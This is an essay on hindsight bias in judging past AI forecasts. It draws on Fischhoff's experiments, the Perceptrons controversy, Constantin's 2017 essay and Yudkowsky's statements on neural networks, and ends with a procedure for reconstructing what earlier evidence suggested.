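| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
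|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability after reading that it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading the outcome also changed which facts students considered important. In one class, students who believed the British had won rated the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

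People can reasonably raise a probability when they learn an outcome, because they may learn something about mountain warfare from it. So Fischhoff asked new groups to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a related study, people predicted what President Nixon would do on his 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving the events they thought had occurred higher probabilities than they had.

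Later researchers found the bias in many other settings, from labour disputes to medical diagnosis, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful direct repeat of the 1975 experiments and two failures. The success, from 2021, tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The other may be the same study under another title, since both examined depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words. The bias is well supported, but its size varies too much for anyone to correct a judgement about AI by subtracting 10.8 points.

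### The forecasters people remember

The futurists whom people cite today are a selected group. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, including a collection of 65 predictions of roughly human-level AI. Three groups had made 46 of them, or about 70%:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists.
- 18 came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.
- 23 came from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

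Muehlhauser counts 29 other forecasts, but only 19 would fit his total. The collection's compilers worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, so they may have found these forecasts partly because they knew where to look. Many of the 1990s futurists also corresponded with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

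A survey gives a fairer sample because it includes forecasters whom nobody remembers. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. No such system existed by 2022, except under a very generous definition, so about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic. Among Good, Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg, only Good has clearly missed, partly because several of their dates are still to come. Judging by those five alone would make forecasting look much more reliable than the survey suggests.

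People can also make someone look prescient by quoting only some of their statements. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that recognising patterns might require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, describable job. This sounds like a prediction of deep learning. But two years later he expected little from simulated neural networks for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology produced a breakthrough. He was more hopeful about heuristic programming, in which people write rules of thumb for the machine.

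### Retelling the *Perceptrons* controversy

Histories become simpler as people retell them. A popular example is the story of the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits. In the simplified story, the book ended work on neural networks, and Triple Ampersand (2020) describes a common belief that it led to an "AI winter" of fifteen years without AI research.

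The mathematics was sound but narrow. It applied to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. The smallest example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and an added constant b, the unit has to satisfy four conditions:

- Only the first input is on: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second input is on: w₂ + b > 0
- Neither input is on: b ≤ 0
- Both inputs are on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

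Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. A network with a middle layer can do the task because one unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment", not a proof, that extending the perceptron in this way would be sterile.

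The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined how this judgement came to count as a refutation. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), he argues that the official version developed as symbolic AI was becoming an established field and its researchers needed to justify their methods. At the time, researchers could still interpret the evidence in several ways. His earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), shows that neural network research began to decline before the book. Two other leading groups had already given up neural networks. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak, but he had not been able to raise large sums since the mid-1960s.

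When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history again. Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* made fun of the new version by retelling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, called the "sterile" remark the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. The remark was certainly wrong, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the middle layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the day.

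The choice of version affects the present dispute. If a persuasive book suppressed an idea that was ready to work, today's neglected alternatives to LLMs could be in the same position. If computers were too weak, the episode is more a lesson about hardware. The evidence favours the hardware explanation, but Olazaran did his American interviews in 1989, after the revival, so his witnesses also knew the outcome. His theory of science goes too far in holding that one side's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and so can't explain the win. That may be true of the judgement about middle layers, but no amount of funding could have satisfied the four conditions above.

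Retelling can distort failed forecasts too. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and writers still use the line to illustrate early hype. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying it, and that the same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". Some historians date the start of the AI winter to about 1973, while Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 a boom. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have also documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles.

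### The bet most people made in 2017

Histories tend to leave out abandoned approaches. A short history of deep learning goes from AlexNet to the transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as if each step led naturally to the next. But in 2017, Jack Clark recalled in Burry et al., most people were betting on agents trained from scratch on a series of increasingly hard tasks. DeepMind and OpenAI both had large projects of this kind. Clark says only a few people correctly bet on scaling up models that learn to predict data.

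Someone who said in 2017 that deep learning already had the key pieces would therefore probably have meant those agents. They would have been right about the family of methods but wrong about what to build with it. People now credit the endgame claim for a route that few of its likely supporters would have chosen.

Clark gave his account from memory years later, and he helped found a company that profited from the winning bet. Papers, budgets and job advertisements from 2017 would be better evidence of how most researchers divided their effort. His remark that AI has come "full circle", with agents now built on pretrained models, also calls for caution because it makes the old bet look like half of the right answer, which nobody could have known at the time.

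### Moving the standard

People also change what they count as success. In a 2026 conversation with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel recalled asking him three years earlier if an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't just be AGI. Sanderson had answered that gold would be another benchmark. AI would have improved in general by then, but there would be no single moment when AGI arrived. Models have since reached gold, and Patel now calls the answer wise.

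Sanderson explained that Olympiad problems seem to require creativity, but that people and machines can train for many of them. By 2024, AI could solve a geometry problem in 19 seconds, largely by brute force, but it still struggled with the more playful combinatorics problems. He thinks it would have won gold that year if the exam had contained more geometry. Winning gold, a supposed threshold for general intelligence, thus depended partly on the mix of the six questions.

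Critics often raise the standard after a machine meets it, by deciding that the task was easier than it looked. Enthusiasts can lower it, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas arguably did when he dated AGI back to the first language models. Either change may be honest, because seeing how a machine passes a test teaches people what the test measures. But an observer can't tell an honest revision from a convenient one unless somebody recorded the standard beforehand, as happened with Sanderson's answer.

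In the newer conversation, which took place before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Sanderson described two forms that a proof might take. It might connect existing fields, as when the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a number theorist's formula about the hypothesis from his own work on random matrices. Models that know every field should be good at that. Or it might require a large new body of theory, like the ideas behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would show a different skill. He doubted that either kind of success would tell us much about office work. Mathematicians can now ask which form the proof took, using a distinction that Sanderson drew before the proof existed.

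### Constantin's essay of 2017

Essays written at the time are better evidence than memories, provided one checks the reasons as well as the conclusion. In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (February 2017), Sarah Constantin argued that larger versions of existing deep learning systems would not reach human-level intelligence. She expected that such AI would need a conceptual breakthrough to arrive within about a hundred years. As examples, she classed neural networks and backpropagation as major advances, and LSTMs and convolutional networks as minor ones.

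| Her reason in 2017 | What happened by late 2026 | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| People reason with general statements such as "all men are mortal", and nobody knew how to give these coherent probabilities in a neural network | Models write long formal proofs full of such statements | No, because training didn't require a theory of those probabilities |
| Networks group similar data but lack stable concepts, so "man" might not survive a change from small images to larger ones | Models recognise the same things in images of many sizes and discuss them in text | Mostly no, though she gave no test for telling a concept from a very good grouping |
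| Convolutional networks worked because people understood images, so people would first have to understand concepts | Language models learned from text with no built-in theory of concepts | No |
| More data and computing without basic understanding had disappointed in drug discovery | Larger training runs brought new abilities in language, programming and mathematics | No, the comparison didn't carry over |

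Her central mistake was to assume that if nobody knew how to design something, a network wouldn't learn it. Training can find procedures that a network's designers couldn't write down. She granted that networks might work out how to represent objects "under the hood", but she was sceptical.

Her conclusions have held up better than her reasons. She thought strong AI was very unlikely to come without at least minor advances, and the transformer, which would count as minor on her scale, appeared a few months later. Her main prediction, of a major breakthrough, is still open unless one thinks AGI has already arrived. She also allowed that narrower AI could have large economic effects, so she could be right about strong AI even if existing methods lead to transformative AI.

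The text generators of early 2017 gave little reason to disagree with the essay, though it would be easy to call it short-sighted now. Even Gwern, who by then thought deep learning might lead to AGI, did not expect anyone to reach it by running a 2016 text network on a million graphics cards.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky's record is harder to score because he made several claims. In blog posts from the late 2000s, he mocked the idea that neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. He wrote that outsiders had repeated this idea for three decades and no general intelligence had resulted, and he called himself "no fan of neurons". But in a 2008 chapter on AI risk, he listed neural networks among techniques that had grown powerful over decades. He objected there that users couldn't see how a network reached its decisions, and he feared that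 the field would develop powerful methods nobody could make safe.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hadn't expected stacking more transformer layers to lead to AGI, and that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought the approach would go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he agreed.

People still dispute what Yudkowsky was wrong about. Critics say that nobody who expected neural networks to succeed would have written those blog posts. They point out that he admired one robot with a neural network, but it had about twenty neurons and its builders understood each one. Gwern replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that networks could work, had objected mainly on grounds of safety, and had misjudged the timing, as almost everyone did. Another defender noted that the networks of 2007 needed further advances to produce modern AI.

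Separating the claims resolves much of this:

- **Neural networks can never be intelligent.** The quoted statements don't say this.
- **They are not a promising route.** The blog posts strongly imply it, and it was a serious misjudgement.
- **Transformers will stop short of what GPT-4 can do.** By his own account he believed this, and he was wrong.
- **Stacking transformer layers won't produce AGI.** GPT-4 made this less likely but did not refute it.
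- **Networks are opaque and hard to make safe.** This has held up well.

One defender also suggested that Yudkowsky would have kept quiet about a promising but dangerous method, so his public doubts might not show what he believed. A critic answered that Yudkowsky could have published a hash of his prediction, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it but would have let him prove later what he had written. Without one, nobody can get credit for a correct forecast they kept secret.

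### Surprise among people who were watching

Gwern followed deep learning closely after AlexNet and was still surprised. Around 2009, Gwern had read old journals about 1980s AI and found excellent software running unimpressive expert systems and robots. Deep learning looked like the reverse, with graphics cards that were miserable to program but systems that were uncannily good at perception, where AI had always struggled. Then Go programs, which people had hoped would beat a professional in a few years, became far better than any human player in about seven months.

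Gwern asks which graph a sensible person should have believed beforehand. Graphs of computing power existed, but Gwern, who usually trusts trends, couldn't remember one showing neural networks improving. Anyone who now says the trend was obvious should be able to produce the graph as it looked at the time.

Gwern's explanation for the delay, that neural networks had to wait for cheap hardware, may contain some hindsight too. Gwern writes that "there is no alternate history" in which they triumph in the 1970s, and the weak computers of that decade are a good reason to agree. But hardware gives less reason to think the breakthrough had to wait until 2012, because Gwern also says that the right techniques could have impressed people years earlier on existing supercomputers.

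### A procedure for checking a judgement

Fischhoff's later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For a claim about AI, a reader could do this as follows:

1. List the pieces that seem to be missing. For each one, write down a test, a deadline and how large an advance it should take.
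2. Collect forecasts by date or from surveys, so that fame doesn't decide which ones count. Record the failures of enthusiasts and sceptics alike.
3. Ask what the evidence would have suggested in 2012, 2017 and 2022, using only what people knew in each year.
4. Only then compare those answers with what happened.

Anyone who chooses a test of multi-step reasoning today, for example, already knows the results. But the test in Patel's question, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, dates from 2023, before the results were known. Constantin's examples provide a scale for measuring the size of the advance.

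In 2012, AlexNet labelled a picture in a single pass, which gave no evidence about long reasoning. In a 2012–2013 poll of AI researchers, more respondents chose cognitive science than neural networks as a likely contributor to human-level AI. A fair observer at the time would have expected reasoning to come from something other than neural networks.

In 2017, the evidence suggested using neural networks for quick judgements and a separate component for reasoning. Marcus quotes a 2016 rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a prominent supporter of deep learning, that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. AlphaGo planned many moves ahead, but it did so with a search procedure that people had written. Soon afterwards Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that researchers needed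 to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality.

By 2022, the evidence had become mixed. That year, Google researchers found that a large language model solved many more school mathematics problems when its prompt showed it how to write out the steps. But in the Scientific American article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus still considered reasoning a major weakness of deep learning. An observer could reasonably have expected either that the same methods would bring more progress or that something new would be needed.

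Models reached gold in 2025, after companies had begun to train them with reinforcement learning on written chains of reasoning. On this test, sceptics who expected reasoning to need a separate symbolic component were wrong. Enthusiasts who expected larger pretraining runs alone to supply it were also wrong, since GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 but scored lower on general ability. Bengio was closest, because the solution extended deep learning. It was at most a minor advance on Constantin's scale, because it needed no new kind of network.

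For continual learning, readers can still set a test before the results are known. One reader might predict that, by the end of 2028, a model that has done a hundred jobs for one client will do the next job clearly better than a fresh copy that has only the notes from those jobs. Someone who holds the strong reading might instead predict that the fresh copy will do as well as an experienced employee. Each should also write down now how large an advance they expect their predicted result to require.
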